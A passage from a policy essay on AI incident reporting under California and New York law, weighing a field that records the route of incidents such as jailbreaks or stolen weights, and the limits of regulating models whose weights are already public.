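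Companies would also have less reason to slant their answers, because their deadlines and penalties wouldn't depend on them. The yearly summaries from California and New York could then count incidents by route, which readers may not be able to do otherwise. Because there are so few large developers, a summary that listed a single theft might reveal whose model was stolen, so the states might have to combine several years of data. New York's new office could perhaps add a field for the route without new legislation, since the amended law lets it consider further reporting requirements.

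Officials would have to interpret the totals carefully. According to Invicti, prompt injection would have fallen out of OWASP's top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incident records alone, even though specialists voted it the biggest risk. OWASP attributed the low count to good defences. A state's count of jailbreaks, however, could be low because the law doesn't require companies to report most of them.

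That is also the main weakness of the route field. It improves reports that companies already have to make but doesn't add any, so none of the six results would change. A Californian developer whose weights had been stolen would still not have to report it until somebody was hurt. For harm that has already happened, the field is probably the better option, because a broad duty covers every route and the form records which one was used. Stolen weights also need the separate trigger, because that report is meant to warn officials before the harm.

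### What wording cannot fix

No duty on a developer can restore its control over weights people have already downloaded. The useful duties all apply before release, so even a perfectly drafted robustness clause comes too late for a model whose weights are public.

Duties on platforms would reach a little further. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, as Gomes notes, and many were altered versions of other models. A rule could require platforms to remove altered models that their publishers advertise as having no safeguards, though this would mainly hinder casual users.

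Gomes proposes moving some of the control into chips that can verify and record what people run on them. This is the only proposal here that might affect a copy of a model after it has left the developer, and whoever ran the verification system would hold that control. Gomes acknowledges difficulties with older chips, large-scale operation and civil liberties. Ordinary computers can already run smaller models, and their owners would have little reason to replace working machines with ones that monitor their use.

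Better wording can't supply missing evidence either. Even under a reporting duty, developers can't tell officials about misuse they have no way of discovering. A ban on copying weights has little effect on a thief whom nobody identifies, or one in a country that won't extradite him. To limit the harm from copies already out of reach, governments have to rely on ordinary criminal investigations and better protection for likely targets.
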